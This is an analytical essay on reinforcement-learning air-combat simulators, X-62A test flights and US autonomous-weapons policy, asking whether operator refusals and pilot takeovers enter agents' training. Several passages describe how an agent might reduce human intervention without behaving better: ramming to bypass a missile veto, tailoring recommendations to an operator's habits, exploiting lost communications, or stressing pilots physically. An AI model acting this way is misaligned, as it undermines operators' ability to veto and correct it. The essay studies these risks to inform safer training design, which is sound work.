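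In *BVR Gym* (2024), Scukins, Klein and colleagues describe a simulator from the aircraft maker Saab and Sweden's Royal Institute of Technology. It defines a launch action but automates it in the published experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025), Palmas trained a ground-based agent to assign weapons to attacking drones. Two other environments, useful for comparison, train agents only to fly. Strand, Gorton and colleagues present the Norwegian defence research establishment's LEAD in *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023), and the test pilot Gregory Search presents Tunnel, an F-16 environment, in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

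| Environment | Operator in the agent's input | Human approval of shots | What can block or delay a shot | What the reward counts | What ends an episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVR Sim (Sun and Tan) | None described | No | No radar track, no missile left | Position, speed, launches, missile results, survival, winning | A decided fight, loss of all learning aircraft, or a time limit |
| Dogfight (Li and colleagues) | None | No | Nothing, but a launch without a lock wastes the only missile | Distance, aim, altitude, launches, a missile hit | A kill or a step limit |
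| BVR Gym dogfight (Scukins and colleagues) | None | No | Launch is automatic once conditions allow it | +1 for a kill, −1 for any other ending | A kill, the agent's own loss, or 16 minutes |
| Brazilian proposal (Dantas and colleagues) | None | No | Not specified | Estimated probability of mission success | Not specified |
| Drone defence (Palmas) | None | In intended use, not in training | Time to turn, lock on and recharge | Damage to protected zones | No attacking drone left |
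| LEAD formation flight (Strand and colleagues) | None | No shots | No shots | Closeness to the assigned position | 360 seconds, or 180 with almost no reward |
| Tunnel (Search) | None in the default task | No shots | No shots | User's choice; the task is to reach the far end | Contact with a wall |

None of the seven descriptions includes an operator who can refuse or delay a shot during training. The evidence is strongest for the environments of Li, Scukins and Palmas, whose papers list the agent's inputs, its actions and every part of the reward. The Brazilian paper is a two-page proposal without results, and Sun and Tan name only the main types of the 40 features that describe each aircraft or missile. The code could still contain an operator that a paper leaves out, but anyone can check this for BVR Sim, BVR Gym, the dogfight and the drone defence, whose code is public.

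The seven are also a small and skewed sample. All are unclassified and come from open papers, and most simulate only a handful of aircraft. Search points out that Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and Boeing own powerful simulations that most research teams cannot use. An operator seems more likely to appear in simulators that armed forces built for planning. For example, Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2022) report in *ASA* that the Brazilian one lets users define "command decisions", so an analyst could presumably write an order to hold fire into a scenario. Other open papers may also include a simulated approver, particularly those on lost communications.

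### Learning when to launch

Li and colleagues' agent controls the rudder, elevator, ailerons and missile launch. Its input is 13 numbers covering the opponent's relative position and health, the orientation of both aircraft, the angle between its own flight path and the opponent, and the state of the lock and the missile. To get a lock, it must keep the opponent in range and within 15 degrees of its flight path for five seconds. At every step, the reward function subtracts points for distance from the opponent and for the angle between the flight path and the opponent, and subtracts four more if the aircraft is too high or too low. It also subtracts 6 points for a launch and adds 800 for a missile hit.

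If an operator had to approve the launch, a refusal would postpone the 800 points. At the agent's discount factor of 0.99, a 50-step delay would lower their present value to about 484, and the penalties for distance and angle would continue in the meantime. The launch penalty is too small to discourage requests for approval. Even if each request carried a 6-point penalty, requesting approval would have a positive expected value whenever the chance of getting both an approval and a hit exceeded 0.75 per cent, ignoring the option of waiting for a better shot.

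Li and colleagues report that the trained agent could bring down its opponent with a missile or by ramming it. They wanted it to use the missile and gave no success reward for ramming. But the distance penalty shrinks to zero at collision, which may be why the agent learned to ram anyway. An approval step for the missile would not have covered ramming, and every refusal would have made ramming more attractive by comparison. An agent can therefore get around a veto without attacking the operator or the radio link, if it has another action with a similar result that the operator does not control.

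Human restraint might also enter training through demonstrations. Li and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with imitation of an expert, but the expert was the simulator's built-in pilot, a set of rules that flies towards the opponent and launches when it has a lock. The 20 fights it supplied contained no example of a person who had a shot and decided not to take it.

### The nearest exceptions

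Some environments have part of what a simulated operator would need. In LEAD, friendly aircraft exchange datalink messages that contain estimates of aircraft positions but no orders. Remote operators can join a LEAD scenario over a standard network connection for military simulators. For training, though, Strand and colleagues built a second connection that links only the simulator, the agent's controls and the program that computes the reward, so that learning runs as fast as possible.

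*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a high-level policy that acts somewhat like a commander. It selects which of three types of low-level policy steers each aircraft and fires its cannon. By switching between them, it can take an aircraft out of an attack, much as an interruption would. But it is a policy within the same system, whereas a human may refuse a shot for legal or political reasons that are not part of the score.

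Training can also include periods when the agent cannot fire. The F-16 agents in *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (2026) start without weapons and receive them later, as the exercises get harder. This restriction follows a training schedule and involves no judgement about a target, although it resembles an order to hold fire.

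In research on mixed teams of pilots and drones, *Loyal Wingman Assessment* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2024) proposes a study in which military pilots fly simulated missions alongside autonomous wingmen, then answer questionnaires about how natural and comfortable the wingmen's behaviour is. The pilots evaluate the agents but do not train them. In the airport-defence scenario of *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), people can occasionally intervene in the control of the defending drones, which comes closest to a human veto.

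Palmas's drone defence is a different sort of near-exception, because a human has a veto in the planned system but not in training. In the simulator, 50 drones fly towards an area with three protected zones, worth 2, 5 and 10 points. Four weapons defend the zones, and at each step the agent picks a target drone for each weapon. The reward is zero until a drone hits a zone. The agent then loses the drone's explosive power multiplied by the zone's value. After 80 million training steps, average damage was 40.7 per cent, compared with 52.1 per cent under a hand-written rule.

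Palmas stresses that the agent is a decision-support tool, not a fully autonomous controller. Human operators would approve or change its recommendations in real time. In training, however, the agent's choices went straight to the weapons, delayed only by turning, locking on and recharging. The evaluation worked the same way, so the reduction in damage was measured without a human approving or changing the agent's choices.

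An operator would have trouble keeping up. A step lasts 0.1 seconds, so four weapons need up to 40 assignments per second, although many would repeat the previous one. The fastest drones fly at 30 metres per second and may start just under 100 metres from the edge of a protected zone, so the first can reach it in little more than three seconds. If the operator took two seconds to answer, such a drone would fly 60 metres in that time. The operator would probably have to approve a general plan in advance or intervene only occasionally.

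If Palmas had added an operator who rejects some of the assignments, the agent would lose reward whenever a rejection let a drone through. That loss would still count in training if it came several seconds after the rejection. With the agent's discount factor of 0.998, damage ten seconds away keeps about 82 per cent of its weight, far more than it would have had for PHANG-MAN.

The agent can only aim weapons at hostile drones, so it could not attack this operator, but it could change its advice. If the operator usually approved the nearest drone as a target, the agent might learn to recommend near drones even when one further away was more dangerous, because a rejected recommendation would waste time. The operator would then refuse less often, but he would be a weaker check because training would have fitted the advice to his habits.

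### A fixed rule and a person's answer

Simulators that train an agent to fire usually include conditions under which it can't. In BVR Sim, the agent asks to fire, and the simulator then looks for a target on radar and an available missile. Palmas instead removes impossible choices before the agent picks one. This technique, called action masking, deletes every drone that has already hit something or that a weapon has already destroyed. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, the masked policy picks an allowed action with the probability

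π′(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s)

where the sum runs over all allowed actions b. If the agent favours three drones with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is already down, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4. The agent never picks the forbidden drone, so no refusal takes place.

A no-fire zone could work in the same way, with a mask that removes the firing action while the aircraft is inside. The agent would still lose opportunities to score there, so it might learn to leave the zone before shooting or to draw its opponent out. Designers normally want this, because the rule restricts where the agent shoots, and shooting elsewhere complies with it. Tunnel enforces a boundary more crudely, by resetting the episode when the agent flies into a wall, and the agent has to learn from the consequences.

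Rules of engagement can also be fixed conditions. In a test case from *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), an autonomous weapon may act only if it can positively distinguish targets from non-targets and its classifier has reached at least 88 per cent accuracy on known targets. The simulation is used to test the weapon rather than train it. The developers know the accuracy figure beforehand, so the weapon cannot change it during an engagement. A rule that depended on the classifier's confidence at the moment of firing would be easier to exploit. If an agent trained under such a rule could influence that confidence, say by choosing the angle from which it views an object, training might favour whatever raises it, whether or not the object is a real target.

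A person may answer the same request differently on two occasions, because of new orders, a heavy workload or information that the agent doesn't have. Call the probability of approval q. The value of asking is then

Q(s, ask) = q · Q(yes) + (1 − q) · Q(no)

where Q(yes) and Q(no) are the expected returns after each answer. Under a fixed rule that depends only on the state, q is either 0 or 1 in each state. With a person it can be anything in between.

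But random outcomes are not enough to simulate an operator. Palmas's weapons also fail at random, with a probability that depends on how far off the aim is, and the agent can improve its chances only by aiming better. An operator's q may depend on the target, but also on what the operator can see, how much time there is and whether the request arrives at all. An agent that can affect any of these other factors can raise q without choosing a better target. If a simulated operator refused, say, 30 per cent of requests at random, the agent would therefore learn nothing about people from the refusals, and could reduce their number only by asking less often.

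Adding an operator's refusal to BVR Sim would take little code. It could be one more condition beside the radar track and the missile count, and Sun and Tan's adapter for one learning library already has a placeholder for a list of available actions. Deciding when the operator refuses would be harder because it requires a model of a person.

### Why designers leave the operator out

Most of this research is about tactics, and much of it serves the training of human pilots. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024) explain in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* that pilots practise against simulated aircraft so predictable that instructors have to control many aspects of them by hand. Better agents would free the instructors from this work. The researchers want to reduce the need for human intervention, so they have little reason to build it into the agents' training.

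In many of these simulators, the agent also replaces the human decision-maker. The Brazilian agent represents a fighter aircraft and makes its pilot's choices, including when to fire. Real pilots would be involved only after training, to compare their performance with the agent's. An enemy pilot may well need a commander's permission, but the agent in training would observe at most a delay.

The same survey mentions that agents developing new tactics can explore strategies "with few restrictions", and a veto is a restriction. Scukins and colleagues treat holding fire as a question of timing. A pilot who fires too early may reveal the aircraft's position, and one who waits too long may become the first target.

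Speed is another reason, as the figures for BVR Sim show. Sun and Tan report test runs of about 22.5 million steps with two aircraft on each side. At 0.4 seconds per step, that is roughly 104 days of flight. The simulator can compute this in less than two days at its measured speed, but a live operator watching in real time would need all 104. The difference also appears in much smaller projects, such as *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* (2024), which concerns a ground vehicle and not combat. There, a simple algorithm completed 1,000 episodes in one to two minutes. The more realistic simulator ran in real time and needed that long for a single episode, so 1,000 would have taken between 17 and 33 hours. A scripted operator would be fast enough, but it could teach the agent useless or harmful habits if it refused for different reasons than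 real people do.

Refusals would also make successes rarer in tasks where they are already rare. In BVR Gym's dogfight, the agent decides every ten seconds, so a 16-minute fight contains up to 96 decisions, and the only reward comes at the end. A missile launch takes two to four minutes of simulated time, and a missile launched out of range is lost. Scukins and colleagues automated the launch mainly so that the agent would not have to do this exploration. In Li and colleagues' dogfight simulator, two of the established algorithms used for comparison never scored a missile hit on an opponent flying in a straight line, even though nobody refused their launches.

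An operator who could refuse launches would make learning harder. If one in 1,000 early runs ends in a lucky hit, and the operator refuses half of all launches at random, the rate drops to about one in 2,000. If a win takes two hits, the share of runs that end in a win falls by three quarters. The same well-judged launch would also succeed in one run and be refused in the next, so the agent would need more runs to learn that it was a good choice.

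By contrast, Palmas found that his agent learned about ten times faster once masking removed pointless choices. A designer who knows in advance which shots an operator would refuse therefore has good reason to mask them, and those refusals then never occur in training. Masks can't handle refusals that depend on something outside the simulator, such as a commander's knowledge that a ceasefire is about to begin.

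## The X-62A: pilots who can take over in flight

Since late 2022, learned agents have flown the X-62A VISTA, a real fighter aircraft, with people aboard who can take over. The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School operates at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its flight controls can imitate those of other aircraft, and they accept an agent's commands as if the agent were flying a simulated aircraft. A takeover in flight can affect what an agent learns only if some record of it is used in later training. Public accounts are much less clear about whether and how this happens than about the flights themselves.

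### How an agent loses control of the aircraft

An automatic system on the X-62A can disengage the agent without a human decision. The Air Current describes this system of "safety trips", which dates from the 1990s and was left unchanged by the engineers when the agents arrived. When the aircraft approaches any of more than 200 monitored limits, the system disengages the agent, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Safety pilots can also disengage the agent on their own judgement, according to Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024). *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis of a neural-network controller, classes the trips as a second automatic switch and the human as the "last line of safety".

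An agent can avoid safety trips only by staying within the limits, because the trips depend on measurable quantities. A pilot's decision to take over may also depend on how alarming a manoeuvre looks or feels, so an agent could in principle make takeovers rarer without flying more safely.

A newer system takes control away gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter that mixes the pilot's command with the command for a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees:

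executed command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command

The weight λ is close to 0 far from any limit and reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the aircraft can still turn back safely. If the pilot commands a roll of 60 degrees per second, the backup command is 20 and λ is 0.5, the aircraft rolls at 40. The team flew the filter on the X-62A in September 2024, with human pilots who deliberately tried to break the limits. The filter kept the aircraft within the altitude and boundary limits, and the load on the aircraft exceeded its limit by only fractions of a g. No learned agent flew in these tests, but the team also intends the filter for agents. It would then be a partial form of action replacement, which again raises the choice between recording the command the agent proposed and the one the aircraft executed.

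### The dogfights

Agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which held the AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020, first flew the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) lists EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) as developers. Their agents used simulated weapons against simulated adversaries. In September 2023, after 21 test flights, the X-62A fought an F-16 flown by a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. DARPA and the Air Force announced these fights in April 2024 but didn't disclose who won.

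Kohler reports that the test pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, said the same about the earlier flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Both statements are about whether pilots had to take control, not how often the automatic trips disengaged an agent. However, a speaker in a DARPA video said that no agent had broken the safety rules for practice fights (The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*). The crew also switched between agents in the air to compare them, so an agent could be replaced for reasons unrelated to how it flew.

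If the statements are accurate, the dogfights included no human veto that an agent could have learned from. They are good evidence that the agents flew acceptably, but they show little about how an agent reacts to a takeover.

### Have Remy

In a 2025 project called Have Remy, Lockheed Martin and students of the Test Pilot School developed agents to evade missiles. Lockheed Martin made the project public in February 2026. Aerospace America reports that the company built "dozens of different agents" and put them through simplified simulations with randomised conditions. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said the hope was that real flight would fall within the range of conditions an agent had already met. The best agents moved on to more detailed simulators, and at least five flew on about half a dozen flights in the autumn.

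The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then flew the aircraft against a simulated missile. The crew took over when the agent had dodged the missile, the missile had hit, or the aircraft had exceeded safety limits. They then landed or set up another run. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points, which are separate trials within a flight.

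A crew takeover was therefore the normal end of a Have Remy run, and in most cases it was probably not a veto, because the agent had nothing left to do after a successful escape. Only takeovers for safety reasons cut short attempts that might otherwise have continued, and neither Lockheed Martin nor the participants say how many such takeovers there were. A Lockheed Martin executive quoted in Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) was describing only the evasive manoeuvre when he said that "the pilot didn't have to do anything".

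Later tests and aircraft also have pilots who can take over. The X-62A carried safety pilots in April 2026, when an agent used a live infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet (New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*). In July, DARPA (2026) announced flights of another modified F-16, whose pilot can change between human and AI control with a switch.

### Before the flight

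Simulator training runs too many missions for a person to oversee live. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* puts the company's training at millions of dogfights a day, and Lockheed Martin refers to billions of simulated missions for Have Remy. Neither company mentions a simulated safety pilot, though a program could have played that part at such speeds.

Flight-safety rules entered training late. Hefron said the early simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading it, and that the team added them before the live flights. Shield AI also lists "knock-it-off" criteria for its flights, named after the call that ends a practice fight. They included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. Johns Hopkins APL built further rules into the software it made to connect the agents to the X-62A.

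None of these organisations explains how the rules worked in training. A simulator could subtract points for going below 10,000 feet, end the run there, or block the command that would take the aircraft lower. Ending the run without further reward would in effect train the agent with an automatic takeover that reduces its total reward, so the agent would learn to stay above 10,000 feet, as the designers want.

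People had more say once training was over. Shield AI expected an agent to win more than 90 per cent of the fights it started on the offensive and lose fewer than 10 per cent of those it started on the defensive, and it also measured how smoothly the agent flew. In Have Remy, students sat in a cockpit simulator and watched the agents perform the manoeuvres planned for flight. They could presumably object to what they saw, and their feedback helped shape the agents. But Aerospace America doesn't report that they interrupted runs or that an interruption changed an agent's score.

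DARPA also used sensors in L-29 training jets to measure pilots' physical responses to an agent's flying, looking for clues to whether they trusted the agent. These data might help predict when a pilot would take over, but DARPA presents the work as a study of trust and does not mention using the data to train agents.

### From flight data back to training

A flight can affect an agent even if the agent doesn't learn during it. The Air Force Research Laboratory flew its own agents on the X-62A in December 2022, and an official it quotes said the team could update agents from flight data and fly them again within hours. He credited the safety trips, which make it acceptable to fly an agent that has just changed. According to Aerospace America, the dogfight programme often changed its software overnight and loaded it while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air.

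"Updating from flight data" may mean, among other things, that engineers use the data to correct the simulator's model of the aircraft. In that case, a takeover only marks where the useful data stop. Lockheed Martin says it recreated in simulation how the agents behaved in real flights, and developed and tested updates in hours. The Aviationist found it unclear whether Have Remy repeated a cycle of training and flying or went through the stages once.

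Engineers may also turn a pilot's objection into a new rule, as Shield AI describes. On early flights, pilots found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the opponent, and the engineers built this constraint into training. Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately. As with the experts who watched playbacks of PHANG-MAN's fights, the pilots' objection changed only the next round of training, so the agent had nothing to gain from influencing them.

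The most important way for vetoes to enter training is directly, when a learning algorithm receives the flight records themselves, including pilot takeovers. No public account confirms that any X-62A team trained an agent this way.

### Three ways to record a takeover

Suppose a team did feed flight records to an algorithm that corrects each estimate using the value of the next situation. For the agent's last action before a takeover, the corrected estimate would normally move towards

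r + γV(s′)

where r is the reward for that step, s′ is the situation at the moment of the takeover, and V(s′) is the return the agent could expect from there if it kept control. The takeover means that nobody observes this return, so the team has to decide what to put in its place.

The learning algorithm can discard the step, so that the takeover changes no estimate. It can treat the takeover as a neutral end of the run and keep V(s′), the estimated value of the next state, as if the agent had flown on. Or it can set V(s′) to zero because the agent received no further reward. The last action is then credited with γV(s′) less, and later updates pass part of that loss back to the actions before it.

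The difference can be large. Take an invented agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that has 200 steps left when the pilot takes over, and that earns or loses one point per step:

| Record of the takeover | Target for the last action if each step earns a point | Target if each step loses a point |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded | None | None |
| Neutral end | 86.7 | −86.7 |
| Loss of future reward | 1 | −1 |

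Only the record that sets future reward to zero gives the takeover a cost, short of an explicit penalty. In the right-hand column, the same record makes the takeover a relief. This could have mattered in a project like Have Remy, where some of the missiles were impossible to evade. If an agent loses 100 points for a hit and nothing for breaking a safety limit, and either event ends the run, its best response to such a missile is to dive through the altitude floor. The designers would have to make breaking the limit at least as expensive as being hit. (Have Remy's actual reward is unpublished.)

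Discarding whole runs rather than single steps has a side effect. A risky manoeuvre might return 100 points when it works but alarm the pilot into taking over half the time. If only the completed runs remain, the manoeuvre appears to be worth 100 points, more than a safe one that always returns 80. The agent would then learn to prefer the manoeuvre that pilots keep stopping, even though takeovers carry no penalty.

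The record also needs a reason for each takeover. A pilot may disengage an agent because it is diving at the ground, a safety trip has fired, or the test is over. If the log contains only "agent off", the algorithm has to treat a planned landing and an emergency the same way.

DARPA, the Air Force, Lockheed Martin, Shield AI and APL do not say in their public accounts which method they used, or whether takeovers entered the training data. Press releases and interviews rarely cover such details, so the omission isn't evidence for any of the possibilities.

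Even if takeovers were penalised, an X-62A agent would have had few ways to prevent them. Search notes that agents in the dogfight programme controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, so they had no command that could disable the safety switch. They could affect the pilots physically, though, because the pilots were on board. Wang called his Have Remy flight "extremely nauseating", and Singletary and colleagues point out that excessive loads can make a pilot lose consciousness. Training could reinforce such an effect only if the simulator included the pilot's body or the algorithm learned from many real flights. A hundred test points are very few compared with billions of simulated missions. The automatic trips would also still work if the pilot were unable to act.

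### Weapons that keep learning in service

Real interventions would be much more common in a fleet that learned from its own missions. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told The War Zone that "fleet learning" would put the best available AI pilot on every aircraft. He didn't specify whether the aircraft would change their policies during missions or receive updates from a central training system. The Air Force plans to buy more than a thousand uncrewed combat aircraft. If a thousand aircraft each flew 100 missions a year and operators intervened in 1 per cent of them, an algorithm would have 1,000 interventions a year to learn from.

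Ayeza Areej explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that most AI systems learn from fixed data and then stop. A system that keeps learning in service may behave differently from the version that passed its tests, and an enemy can distort its data through camouflage and deception. Areej cites recent attacks in Ukraine in which drones reportedly chose targets without a human, but stresses that these drones were not adapting to battlefield data. Learning in service is therefore mainly a concern about future weapons.

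Areej's remedies include continuous monitoring and reliable ways to intervene or switch a weapon off. If the weapon learns from its missions, each use of these controls may become training data. An update that counts interventions as lost reward could favour behaviour that operators stop less often. They might stop it less often because it is better, or because they have less chance to notice or prevent it. A test in which the weapon obeyed its operator before the update would not show whether it still obeys afterwards.

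Engineers can remove this pressure by leaving interventions out of the automatic updates or recording them as neutral endings. But the weapon then learns nothing directly when an operator stops it for a good reason. Engineers would have to study those cases and change the rules by hand, as Shield AI did when its pilots complained about closing speed.

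## Human approval of each shot: US policy, the YFQ-44A and the Gripen E

The pilots aboard the X-62A could take control of the whole aircraft from an agent. For weapons, armed forces often make the narrower promise that a person decides whether to fire. US policy is looser, requiring human judgement over the use of force but not a human decision about every shot. Two recent aircraft do leave that decision to a person. Anduril's uncrewed YFQ-44A launched its first missile in July 2026 on an operator's order. In 2025 an AI agent called Centaur flew Saab's Gripen E fighter and signalled to the pilot when to shoot. There is no public account of whether anyone, real or simulated, refused a shot while either aircraft's software was being trained.

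### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary does not define "appropriate levels". The directive does not ban any particular weapon. An official quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that it only lays out requirements.

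The directive distinguishes weapons by what the operator does. The last column of this table follows from its definitions:

| Type of weapon | Operator's part | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects a target or a specific group of targets | The weapon has nothing to engage |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | Can step in and stop an engagement | The weapon engages targets it has selected |
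| Autonomous, unsupervised | Activates the weapon | The weapon engages targets it has selected |

Just Security matches semi-autonomous weapons roughly to the familiar phrase "human in the loop", and operator-supervised ones to "human on the loop".

Even a semi-autonomous weapon does not need approval for each shot. Its software may track targets, rank the ones the operator has selected and choose when to fire. The operator can select a specific target group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft in general. If a pilot selects a flight of four, that one decision could allow the weapon to fire four or more missiles without further approval. A pilot who has second thoughts after the first missile has to interrupt the attack. The directive provides for this separately by requiring clear procedures for switching functions off.

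An operator-supervised weapon can attack unless its operator intervenes, and Hamilton's drone must have worked the same way. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from this review, including those that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target only equipment. The exemption makes sense when the first attacking drone may arrive within seconds, as in Palmas's simulation. But it also means that US policy lets some weapons skip the review even though their agents could gain by preventing the operator from intervening. Anyone who trains an agent for such a weapon should check whether the agent can do this in the simulator.

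Another provision, which resembles an approval step, requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. An agent that controlled such a weapon might have to pause mid-attack and wait for an answer. The provision leaves developers to decide how the agent should acquire that ability.

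### Whether the rules cover operators in training simulations

In Directive 3000.09, "training" means training people. The armed services must certify, for example, that operators have learned what a system can do and how to use it lawfully. The directive mentions simulation only as a testing tool. When software changes after the first operational tests, testers are to use modelling and simulation whenever feasible to check that critical safety features still work. The directive has no rules about the simulator in which an agent learns, the reward it learns from, or a simulated operator. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, it also lacks specific testing protocols for AI. It does require rigorous tests of AI systems, including an analysis of unexpected behaviour.

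These tests could cover an operator's refusals, although the directive does not mention them. The directive lists faulty interaction between human and machine, jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. It also defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A shot fired after an operator had rejected the target would fit that definition, so testers have good reason to include refusals. But these tests examine the finished agent, which could pass or fail whether or not its training included an operator.

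Another gap is that an agent may learn its tactics in a research project before the reviews begin. PHANG-MAN, for example, learned to dogfight for a competition. Senior officials check a weapon's design, legal basis and test plans before formal development starts, which in major programmes means at a decision point called Milestone B. They could still ask how an agent learned, but their checklist does not require them to. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it may not apply to an experimental aircraft that carries only simulated weapons.

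The United Kingdom has its own policy formula, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, so the US text is not a guide to British testing rules.

### The 2026 debate over human selection of targets

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline, which ended on 3 September, and required yearly reviews after that. Whether the Pentagon has issued the update is unconfirmed, and a new text could change any of the rules above.

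The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable" and "steerable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. A weapon that can't fire without a separate human signal could be controllable even if its trained policy took no account of the operator. Training an agent with operator refusals would be one way to steer it, though the memorandum doesn't mention this. The memorandum also orders officials to submit standard test methods for national-security AI within 120 days, which could include tests where an operator refuses approval.

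The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter about future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, a human initiates actions in current systems. The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that the department always keeps a human in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both accounts can be accurate, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter describes a possible future.

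US defense officials and contractors have taken different positions on autonomous weapons. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could imagine AI determining what to hit, but that people must be confident it will use violence only where they intend. Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not put its technology into fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use the technology in any way the Pentagon considered lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

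At UN talks in Geneva in September, the US and Russian delegations got negotiators to drop a clause from a draft agreement on autonomous weapons. The clause would have required a human to check any target identified by AI before a strike, according to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian article that relays a Washington Post report based on three anonymous sources. The talks are advisory so far, and delegates are due to meet again in November to decide whether to seek something more formal.

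If the AI starts attacks and a person only monitors them, the person's silence may again count as permission. An agent could then gain from a broken communications link, which it could not do if a person had to start every attack. Relaxing the requirement that humans select targets would therefore make it more important to know whether an agent's training included refusals and how much reward it lost when refused.

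### The YFQ-44A: an operator orders the shot

The YFQ-44A is one of two designs in the first phase of the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed companions for crewed fighters. It fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a simulated target over the Mojave Desert. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, calls this the first live weapon launch by any drone in the programme. Similar Turkish and Australian drones had fired missiles in December 2025.

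The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that these aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. Mark Shushnar, a vice president at Anduril, said that the company's Lattice software took in a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage the target, and the aircraft fired as instructed.

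The operator acted first in this sequence, so he had no proposal from the aircraft to refuse. He could have prevented the shot by not ordering it. Requiring an order is stricter than an approval step, where the human may get used to agreeing.

General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said the tests confirmed that the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This could mean that a pilot orders a particular attack and the aircraft performs the steps. It could also mean a looser arrangement, in which a pilot sets conditions in advance and the aircraft chooses when to fire once they are met. The directive would allow this in a semi-autonomous weapon, as long as the operator had selected the specific target or group of targets. Shushnar's account of the July shot fits the first reading, but it concerns only one test.

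The Air Force also reports that earlier evaluations checked the data link between aircraft and weapon, and confirmed in simulation that the aircraft executed operator commands precisely. This is evidence of compliance, but it comes from testing, not from an agent's training. The Air Force doesn't say whether the commands included holding fire or cancelling an attack, and an aircraft that executes every order to fire could still behave badly when no order comes or the operator withdraws it.

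Neither the Air Force nor Anduril explains in these accounts how the software acquired its behaviour, or whether reinforcement learning was involved. The decision to fire was probably not learned, because the aircraft only had to carry out an instruction. But the flying that brings an aircraft into position for a shot could be learned separately. In that case the simulator would need a substitute for the operator's order, even if it were only a rule that launches a missile whenever the target is in range. Such a rule acts as a simulated operator that approves every shot immediately, though a training team could include it without regarding it as a model of a person. It is unknown whether Anduril used a rule like this, or a simulated operator that sometimes withheld approval.

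### Centaur on the Gripen E: the agent cues the pilot

Centaur, an AI agent made by the German company Helsing, flew aboard a Gripen E on three test flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025, and by the third it was ready to face a crewed Gripen D. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft by itself, using targets found by the Gripen's sensors, and then cued the pilot to fire simulated weapons. The pilot could presumably ignore a cue, which would be a clear human refusal.

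Helsing initially trained Centaur on Gripen simulation data. Antoine Bordes, the company's vice president for AI, estimated that the agent flew about 50 "pilot years" in only a few hours. TWZ links this figure to the third test flight and explains that the flying was simulated. It is unclear whether the estimate covers all of Centaur's training or only one round.

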